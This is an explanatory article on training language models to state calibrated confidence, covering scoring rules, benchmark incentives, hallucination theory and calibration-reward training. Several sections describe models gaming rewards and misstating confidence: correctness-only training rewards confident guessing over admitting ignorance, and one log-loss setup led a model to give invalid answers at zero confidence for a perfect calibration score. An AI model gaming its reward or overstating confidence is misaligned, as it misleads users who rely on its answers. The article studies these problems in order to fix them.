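# Training language models to be confident on settled questions and uncertain on contested ones

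## Calibration, settledness and stakes

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and companies then train it further to answer questions. Users often cannot check the answers, so they go by how sure the model sounds. Researchers study whether this apparent confidence is a good guide, and which kinds of training make it better or worse. Much of their mathematics comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts in 1950.

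Suppose someone asks a model at what temperature water boils at sea level, whether magnesium supplements help people sleep, and whether a rich country should admit more immigrants.

If someone asks at what temperature water boils, a good answer is just "100 °C." The question is settled, meaning that competent people judge that the evidence leaves no serious rival answer. Adding "most scientists believe" would make the answer worse, because it would imply a doubt that scientists do not have.

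Whether magnesium improves sleep is a harder question. In one trial, *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep*, Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues (2025) gave 155 poor sleepers either 250 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo, and insomnia scores fell further in the magnesium group. But Stadie, Heinzer and Marques-Vidal (2026), in *Magnesium supplements, sleep quality, and nocturnal leg cramps*, call the research inconsistent. *Magnesium*, a 2026 review, reports that some studies found better sleep but describes strong evidence as limited, citing a high risk of bias. A flat yes would overstate this evidence and "nobody knows" would ignore the trial, so a good answer is something like "possibly; at least one placebo-controlled trial found a benefit, but the studies disagree and many are weak."

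Gallup's *Immigration* (2007), a running record of the firm's surveys, includes a question on whether immigration should be kept at its present level, increased or decreased. Semafor's *Americans’ support for immigration falls from record high, poll finds* reports that 73% of US adults called immigration a good thing in Gallup's June 2026 poll. Majorities thought legal immigration fills gaps in the workforce and brings in tax revenue, while views of its effect on housing and on jobs for US-born workers were more negative. Economists can study each of these effects, and a model can report their findings with whatever confidence the studies support. But two people who agreed on every finding could still disagree about how many immigrants to admit, because one gives more weight to the newcomers' welfare and the other to the welfare of people already in the country. A good answer lays out the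 findings and the competing values without presenting one side's conclusion as fact.

Magnesium and immigration are both contested topics, but informed people disagree about them for different reasons, and the usual tools for measuring confidence work for only one of the two.

### Calibration and discrimination

Those tools start from two quantities. A model's confidence, q, is the probability it gives, in numbers or words, that its answer is right. Its true chance of being right, p, is how often its answers of that kind are correct. A model is calibrated when q equals p, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

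Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's confidence can appear in several ways. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. It can also state a figure such as "80% sure", hedge, or refuse. A model that is calibrated in one of these ways may not be calibrated in another, and an ordinary user never sees the token probabilities.

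A hypothetical model answers ten questions, five easy and five hard. It gets all the easy ones and two of the hard ones right, for seven out of ten overall. Four versions of this model give the same ten answers and differ only in the confidence they attach to them.

| Stated on the easy five | Stated on the hard five | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
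| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, counting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − confidence|

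The version with a stated confidence of 80% on the hard questions gets 40% of them right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.40 on half the answers and matches it on the other half, so its ECE is 0.20.

The version that states 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because all ten answers fall in one group and seven of them are right. But its stated confidence is useless to a reader who wants to know which answers to distrust, because it is the same for every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the same example of a model that always states 0.7, and Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn in *CALIBER* that any model can look well calibrated by stating its average accuracy on every question.

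The constant model lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. With confidences of 100% on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones, the right answer has higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in 6, which gives 18/21, or 0.86. Chance gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so raising the confidence on the hard questions from 40% to 80% leaves it at 0.86, even though that confidence is now far too high. Papers therefore tend to report a calibration measure alongside AUROC.

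Ten answers are far too few to estimate any of this, and even on large samples ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. The measures are easy to add to a benchmark that already marks answers right or wrong, since it needs only a confidence figure for each answer, but developers mostly leave them out. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included some.

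### Why squared error rewards an honest number

The last column of the table is the Brier score, the average squared distance between q and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score distinguishes the informative model (0.12) from the constant one (0.21).

It also has a property that makes it suitable for training. Suppose an answer has true chance p of being right and the model states q. With probability p the answer is right and the loss is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it is wrong and the loss is q². The expected loss is therefore

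L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The slope of this curve is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). It is negative below p, zero at p and positive above it, so the loss is smallest at exactly q = p. Multiplying out gives the same result in a form that is easier to read:

L(q) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The (q − p)² term is the penalty for misstating the chance that the answer is correct. The p(1 − p) term remains even when the model states that chance accurately, because the answer could still be right or wrong.

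When p = 0.7, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. Stating 90% or 50% gives 0.25, because the penalty is the same for overclaiming and underclaiming by the same amount.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the loss were the distance between q and the outcome, without the square, then at p = 0.7 the average loss would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%. Training on that score would teach a model to claim certainty about anything more likely than not. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, is proper. Developers use it as the loss in pretraining, as discussed below.

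### Where doubt comes from

All of this assumes that p exists and that someone can eventually mark the answer right or wrong. Whether that assumption holds depends on why the answer is in doubt.

Often the model lacks information that people have. For example, it may not have retained a minor painter's birth year, which a museum has on file. A search can fix this, and if it doesn't, the model can answer "I don't know."

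In other cases nobody knows the answer yet, sometimes because the outcome depends on chance and sometimes because the evidence is thin. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates chance with the flip of a fair coin, where no extra context or training data will improve on a forecast of 50%. The magnesium question is an example of thin evidence. A large, careful trial might settle it, but a model cannot settle it by reading the existing studies more closely. Both questions still have a correct answer, so a forecast made today can be checked when the coin lands or if a trial reports its results.

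Other disagreements are about values. For "should a rich country admit more immigrants?" no probability of being correct is defined in the way it is for the coin. The 73% poll figure is a well-established fact about American opinion, not the probability that immigration is good. Some philosophers hold that moral questions have right answers, and they would say that p exists here too. Even if they are correct, the two sides don't agree on a set of right answers to score a model against. Without one, nobody can measure the model's calibration on these questions or train it on them with a Brier score.

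The technical literature usually divides uncertainty into epistemic, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric, which it would not. The magnesium question doesn't fit neatly into either category, since new trials would reduce the doubt but more training on existing text would not. Disagreements over values don't obviously fit either category. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), another survey, calls the two-way split too crude for language models.

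A single confidence number is even cruder, because it can be the same for questions that call for different responses. A model might state 50% for the painter's birth year, the coin and magnesium. The person asking should look up the birth year and accept the odds on the coin, and might reasonably try magnesium for a few weeks to see if it helps.

There is experimental evidence that the blurring does harm. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 ways of measuring confidence on five models, using 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer, so that only a gap in the model's knowledge could cause doubt. Another had several right answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third was too vague to answer. Each method was scored by discarding the least confident answers first and tracking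 the quality of the rest, with 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. Confidence that the models stated in words scored 0.611 on the single-answer questions and 0.262 on those with several right answers, the largest fall of any method. The paper's sources of doubt differ slightly from the ones above, and it doesn't cover value disputes. Even so, the result makes it harder to treat low confidence as a sign that the model is probably wrong, since the question may only have several good answers.

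The models may have more information than the number conveys. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity on pairs of minimally different prompts, one of which induced a particular kind of doubt without naming it. When they translated the differences into words, conflicting evidence produced "controversial" and "contentious", and missing information produced "cannot" and "unable". They present this as a preliminary probe. It also doesn't resolve the immigration problem, because people use "controversial" for both disputed evidence and disputed values.

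Stakes are separate from all of these and are how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer for the person asking. For example, two people might ask whether magnesium improves sleep. One is thinking of buying a bottle, and the other plans to give up an insomnia treatment that works and take magnesium instead. The trials are the same for both, but if the model wrongly says yes, the first loses the price of the bottle and the second sleeps badly for some weeks. That difference bears on what the model should do with a given p, including how high p must be before it answers at all, but it is not evidence about magnesium. If the model lowered its confidence because the stakes were high, q would no longer match how often it is right, and a reader who had already allowed for the danger would count it twice.

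### What the stages of training reward

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage rewards something different.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This is the logarithmic score, which is proper. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why this should produce calibrated answers. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer across questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability elsewhere would lower its loss, and long training should make such an easy improvement. They prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest. To test it, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share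 of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models (models with pretraining only) were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. However, a model that is calibrated in how often it gives an answer may not be calibrated in the confidence it states. When Damani and colleagues prompted one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, for an explicit confidence figure, its ECE was 0.53. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but the gap in calibration is very large.

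The next stage is learning from human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method. Developers first train the model on good example answers to questions, still using the next-token loss. People then compare alternative answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores new answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nothing in that score requires q to match p. If raters like an assured tone and cannot tell which assured answers are wrong, training rewards the tone whether or not the answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one family: a base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences between answers. The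 preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

The correctness-only reward, known as RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), is newer and applies where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the expected reward is p and does not depend on q. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after deleting some of the paragraphs the model needed. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. The model's stated confidence, which did not affect the reward, had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer and was right 63% of the time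 would get the same figures. This matches the bottom row of the table above, except that accuracy is slightly lower.

A reward still needs an algorithm that turns it into changes in the model. Many of the experiments in this field use GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage:

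Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers under the correctness-only reward and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. If one of those six is "I don't know", training discourages it as much as a confident error.

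Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If one of eight answers is right, it gets +2.65; if four are right, each gets +1. Some researchers, including Finlay and colleagues, therefore leave out the division. Lambert adds that this gives less weight to hard questions that are rarely answered correctly, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

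With the division in place, only the relative spacing of the rewards within a group matters. Lowering the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −10 changes none of the advantages in a group made up entirely of right and wrong answers. The harsher penalty has an effect only if the group also contains a third kind of response with its own reward, such as declining to answer.

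## Test scoring that rewards guessing, and the proposal to state a penalty

Most tests that developers use to compare finished models score answers like the correctness-only reward, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this scoring is a large part of why models still make up facts. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. Their revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), came out in *Nature* seven months later with an added experiment.

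"Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. In one example, DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author of the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

### Why clean data still produce errors

Suppose the pretraining text contains no false statements. It mentions many people's birthdays, and birthdays follow no pattern. If the text leaves out someone's birthday, the model can learn that a date belongs after "was born on", but not which date. The best prediction spreads the probability evenly over 365 days, and a date drawn from it is wrong 364 times out of 365. Spelling does follow patterns, so pretrained models rarely misspell words.

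Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are in this position using an idea from Alan Turing. The share of a sample that appears exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model, and a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

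The 20% is approximate. In the theorem behind it, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Ignoring δ, if s = 0.2, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million. The paper also shows that some learning method has an error rate close to s, so the bound can't be raised much.

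They reach their more general result by comparing writing with marking. Take an even mix of true statements and random false ones and try to sort them. A language model can do this sorting if one accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − (number of valid statements / number of errors) − δ

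For a single unseen birthday, no method of sorting valid dates from wrong ones beats chance, so the share sorted wrongly is 1/2. With one valid date and 364 wrong ones, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the result of the direct argument above. The general version also covers facts that have a pattern but that the model represents badly. DeepSeek-V3 processes text as tokens, not letters, and when the researchers asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and got the correct answer, 1.

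The remaining term, δ, measures how far the probability the model gives to a certain set of texts differs from how often those texts occur in the training data. This is a different kind of miscalibration from a gap between q and p. A model that answered "I don't know" whenever it was asked for a birthday it hadn't seen in training would write that sentence far more often than it appears in the training data. Its δ would be so large that the bound would no longer guarantee any errors, and the model could avoid them altogether. Its stated confidence could still match its accuracy perfectly. The theorem therefore doesn't show that finished models have to hallucinate, and OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, explicitly rejects that reading because models can abstain.

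### Calibration before and after tuning

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because the next-token loss penalizes this kind of mismatch. They cite Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) and OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report as evidence that pretrained models are calibrated in related ways. They reprint two charts from the GPT-4 report that compare the probabilities the model gave to options A to D on multiple-choice questions with how often those options were correct. The probabilities were close to those frequencies before reinforcement learning and further from them afterwards.

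The damage may be shallower than those charts suggest. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the models that Kadavath and colleagues had tuned on human feedback stopped looking miscalibrated once the researchers adjusted one temperature, a number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Moon found something similar in four families of open models. On 500 multiple-choice questions, the models' overconfidence was on average 9 percentage points higher after preference training than after training on example answers, while accuracy barely changed. After a temperature correction, calibration error and AUROC were almost the same at both stages. Preference training seems to have made the probabilities too extreme without much harming the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. These results are for token probabilities and may not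 apply to the confidence a model states.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Pretraining may explain where the errors come from, but it doesn't explain why later training fails to remove them. Right-or-wrong grading, like the correctness-only reward, never scores a guess below "I don't know". If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on every such test.

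Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a mistaken answer.

A real example comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini ranked lower only because it declined to guess. When the researchers told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%.

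### The stated penalty

Their remedy is to add an instruction to each question that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident". The instruction goes on to say that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With chance p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator is positive, so the score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. To get the highest score, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise.

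| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if p = 0.6 | Expected score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2.)

Penalties for wrong answers are not new. The American SAT used to have one, and the statistician C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. Kalai and colleagues add that test-makers should tell the model the penalty and build it into the big existing benchmarks, since few people look at specialised hallucination tests.

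A single threshold only shows whether the model treats p as above or below t. Many thresholds together show much more. In the *Nature* version abstaining earns t and an error earns 0, which creates the same incentives. Suppose a test draws t evenly between 0 and 1, and a model answers whenever t is below its confidence q. Its average score is

S(q) = pq + (1 − q²)/2

where the first part comes from the questions it answers and the second from those it declines. The slope is p − q, so the best policy is q = p. In fact S is minus half the Brier score plus a term that doesn't depend on q. A test with the full range of thresholds therefore rewards honest confidence just as squared error does, without ever asking for a number.

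Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring with stated thresholds would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The safeguard lowered all four models' ordinary accuracy (GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42) but raised all their scores when the stated penalty was 1 (GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30).

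This is weaker support for printing the penalty than it first appears. The safeguard also helped when a penalty of 1 was hidden, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, so most of the effect comes from having a penalty at all. The researchers also report that with open scoring the safeguard helps even when errors carry no penalty. Abstaining is pointless in that case, so they used a different procedure that picks the better of two answers, which unsurprisingly improves accuracy. Printing the penalty did improve the models' unaided scores, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four unaided models scored below the zero they would have got by refusing every question, even though the penalty was stated.

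### How recent models score

At least one widely cited benchmark, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, now penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites Kalai and colleagues as a reason for doing so. The benchmark asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and counts an abstention as zero, which is equivalent to setting t = 0.5.

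The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions the model failed to get right, so it measures how often the model guessed wrongly when it didn't have the answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). In October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*).

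Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 has 48. Combining each score with the model's hallucination rate gives a rough breakdown of its answers, which we can use to work out how other penalties would affect the ranking.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 65 | 48 | 13 |
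| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads on plain accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes it once the penalty for an error is more than about half a point. Neither model was told about the larger penalty, and either might have answered fewer questions if it had been.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) asks models for a probability instead of letting them abstain. It gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each, and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. It ran each model three times and averaged the Brier score over the questions, counting a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Guessing at random and always saying 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and five models did worse than random guessing. The worst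 was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it got 55% of the questions right. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the scores are mainly useful for showing how far accuracy and calibration can diverge.

Fifty of the questions are meant to be unknowable, such as one asking for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The right confidence for these is 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and the stronger models tended to give about that figure. But they were right far more often, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues interpret as underconfidence. If the answers were unknowable, accuracy should be near 25%, so either the models were lucky on a small set of questions or, perhaps more likely, the options contained clues. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, got 28% right. The models therefore identified the questions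 as unknowable, but the set may not be a clean test of how they handle questions they can only guess at.

### Would new leaderboards change the models?

Kalai and colleagues think that changing leaderboard scoring would change how models are trained, because developers choose their data, architectures and algorithms with headline scores in mind. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same argument when it launched its benchmark. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model in their experiment, so it can't show that the change in training would follow.

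The circumstantial evidence is mixed. Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent benchmark of expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and most models had errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues checked. That fits their view that developers pay little attention to secondary figures. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards. Google's models have changed a great deal since AA-Omniscience launched. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the first version of the test, compared with 11% and 4% for the two Gemini 4 models. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and the timing doesn't prove that the benchmark caused the drop.

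The reward used in reinforcement learning influences a model more directly than any leaderboard. If a developer keeps using a correctness-only reward, every training run still reinforces guessing, whatever the public tests measure. Some researchers have put the penalty into the training reward.

### Who picks t?

Which of the two models in the table above scores higher depends on the penalty. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. But they consider it impractical to work out the harm for every question and every user, and they doubt that developers would agree on one figure. They propose stating the threshold and letting it be arbitrary, or even random. A model that can follow any stated threshold could then score best at all of them, whereas with a hidden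 threshold the ranking depends on a number the model isn't given.

I think stating a penalty works well for tests but much less well for conversations. Users rarely say how sure they need a model to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who asks whether to give up an insomnia treatment for magnesium won't specify a confidence threshold such as t = 0.9, so the model has to infer the stakes from the question. Scoring each response as right, wrong or an abstention also doesn't suit that question. "Possibly; one trial found a benefit, but the studies disagree" is not an abstention, and a grader with a single answer key can't easily mark it right or wrong.

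### Knowing one's limits, or just saying less

A penalty can reduce errors by teaching the model to recognize the questions it is likely to get wrong, or just by making it answer fewer questions. The hypothetical model described earlier gets five easy questions right and two of five hard ones. At t = 0.75, it scores 7 − 9 = −2 if it answers everything, 0 if it declines everything, and 5 if it declines only the hard questions. The penalty therefore rewards a model for telling hard questions from easy ones, but a model that can't do this scores best by declining everything.

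Moon tested which of the two happens when a prompt states the penalty, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model abstained at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one, which it should not do if its estimate of p stayed the same.

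The models evidently had some usable information about how likely they were to be right but did not combine it with the threshold when deciding whether to answer, so ignorance isn't the whole explanation. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert the probability of "yes" into an estimate of p, and had a program compare the estimate with t. The program let through 46% of answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and the accuracy of those answers rose from 71% to 82% to 89%. The models' own "I abstain" decisions let through 7 to 9% at every threshold. However, the program scored below zero at t = 0.75 when Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about more obscure facts.

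These are small models, and larger ones respond better. In Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* experiment, the four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. Their negative scores at the higher penalties mean that they still answered too often. They seem to have partial knowledge of their limits, but to estimate p too high or not fully act on their estimates. An abstention rate alone can't distinguish this from reticence, so Moon recommends that tests also report whether a model's decisions follow the threshold and which questions it chooses to answer.

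## Rewarding an honest confidence score alongside the answer

When a model abstains, readers learn only that its confidence fell below some threshold. They would learn more from a numerical confidence score, and developers can train a model to write one after each answer by making part of the reward depend on that score.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tried an early version of this on GPT-3, using arithmetic questions. They needed a target confidence for every answer, but a single answer is either right or wrong, so they used GPT-3's accuracy on 100 questions of the same type. This mislabels some easy questions. GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, so "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low-confidence label.

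"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3 was right much more often on these (a median of 65%, against 21% in training), so it had to raise its confidence to stay calibrated. It did, but not by enough. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for always stating the single confidence score that worked best in training. On multiplication and division, it did no better than that constant score.

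Lin and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled than ordinary fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning was easier with OpenAI's tools. A proper scoring rule also removes the need for a target confidence score, because a trainer only has to mark each answer right or wrong.

### A reward with two parts

Damani and colleagues, a group at MIT, published a method of this kind in July 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They call it RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

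R = c − (q − c)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

The obvious worry is that a model could get a perfect calibration score by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating 0%. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. The expected reward is p minus the expected squared error, which is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier. So

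expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, p is fixed, and the model maximizes its average reward by stating q = p. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With honestly stated confidence, the average reward is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, 0.16 for one with a 40% chance, and 0 for a deliberately wrong one.

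One point for a right answer is only just enough to make an honest answer score better than a deliberate error. If a right answer earned half a point, an honest 40% answer would earn 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04, and the deliberate error would score higher.

Log loss is also proper, but combining it with a bonus for right answers can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. With a bonus of 1, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The honest attempt earns more only when its probability of being right, p, is above about 0.65. A bigger bonus lowers that threshold but can't bring it to zero, because the difference between an honest forecaster's loss when right and when wrong is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. Under squared error the difference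 is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 always covers it.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a lottery that had five outcomes and unknown odds. The model saw up to five draws and had to predict the next one. It could also give −1, an invalid answer, with a confidence of 0. The version trained with log loss gave the invalid answer almost every time, with zero accuracy and perfect calibration. The version trained with squared error kept predicting, got 34.4% right and had an ECE of 0.02. Log loss doesn't always cause this collapse. On HotpotQA, the question set described earlier, a model trained with log loss got 59.5% right and had an ECE of 0.07.

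### What happened when they trained it

The main experiments trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on HotpotQA and on mathematics. Each of the 20,000 HotpotQA questions came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included one, and a third included neither, so the model could partly judge how likely it was to be right by checking what was missing. The mathematics set had 15,000 problems with numerical answers. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, and then stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. It received a further reward for keeping to this format.

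Damani and colleagues also changed GRPO. They left out the division by the standard deviation because they thought this might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration. They averaged the loss over all tokens in a batch, sampled 32 answers per question, and dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six unfamiliar tasks | ECE | AUROC |
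|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error, and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The HotpotQA columns cover questions with both needed paragraphs present. On new questions with paragraphs removed, ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.08 and AUROC reached 0.80. This result is probably more impressive, since the model had to detect that evidence was missing.

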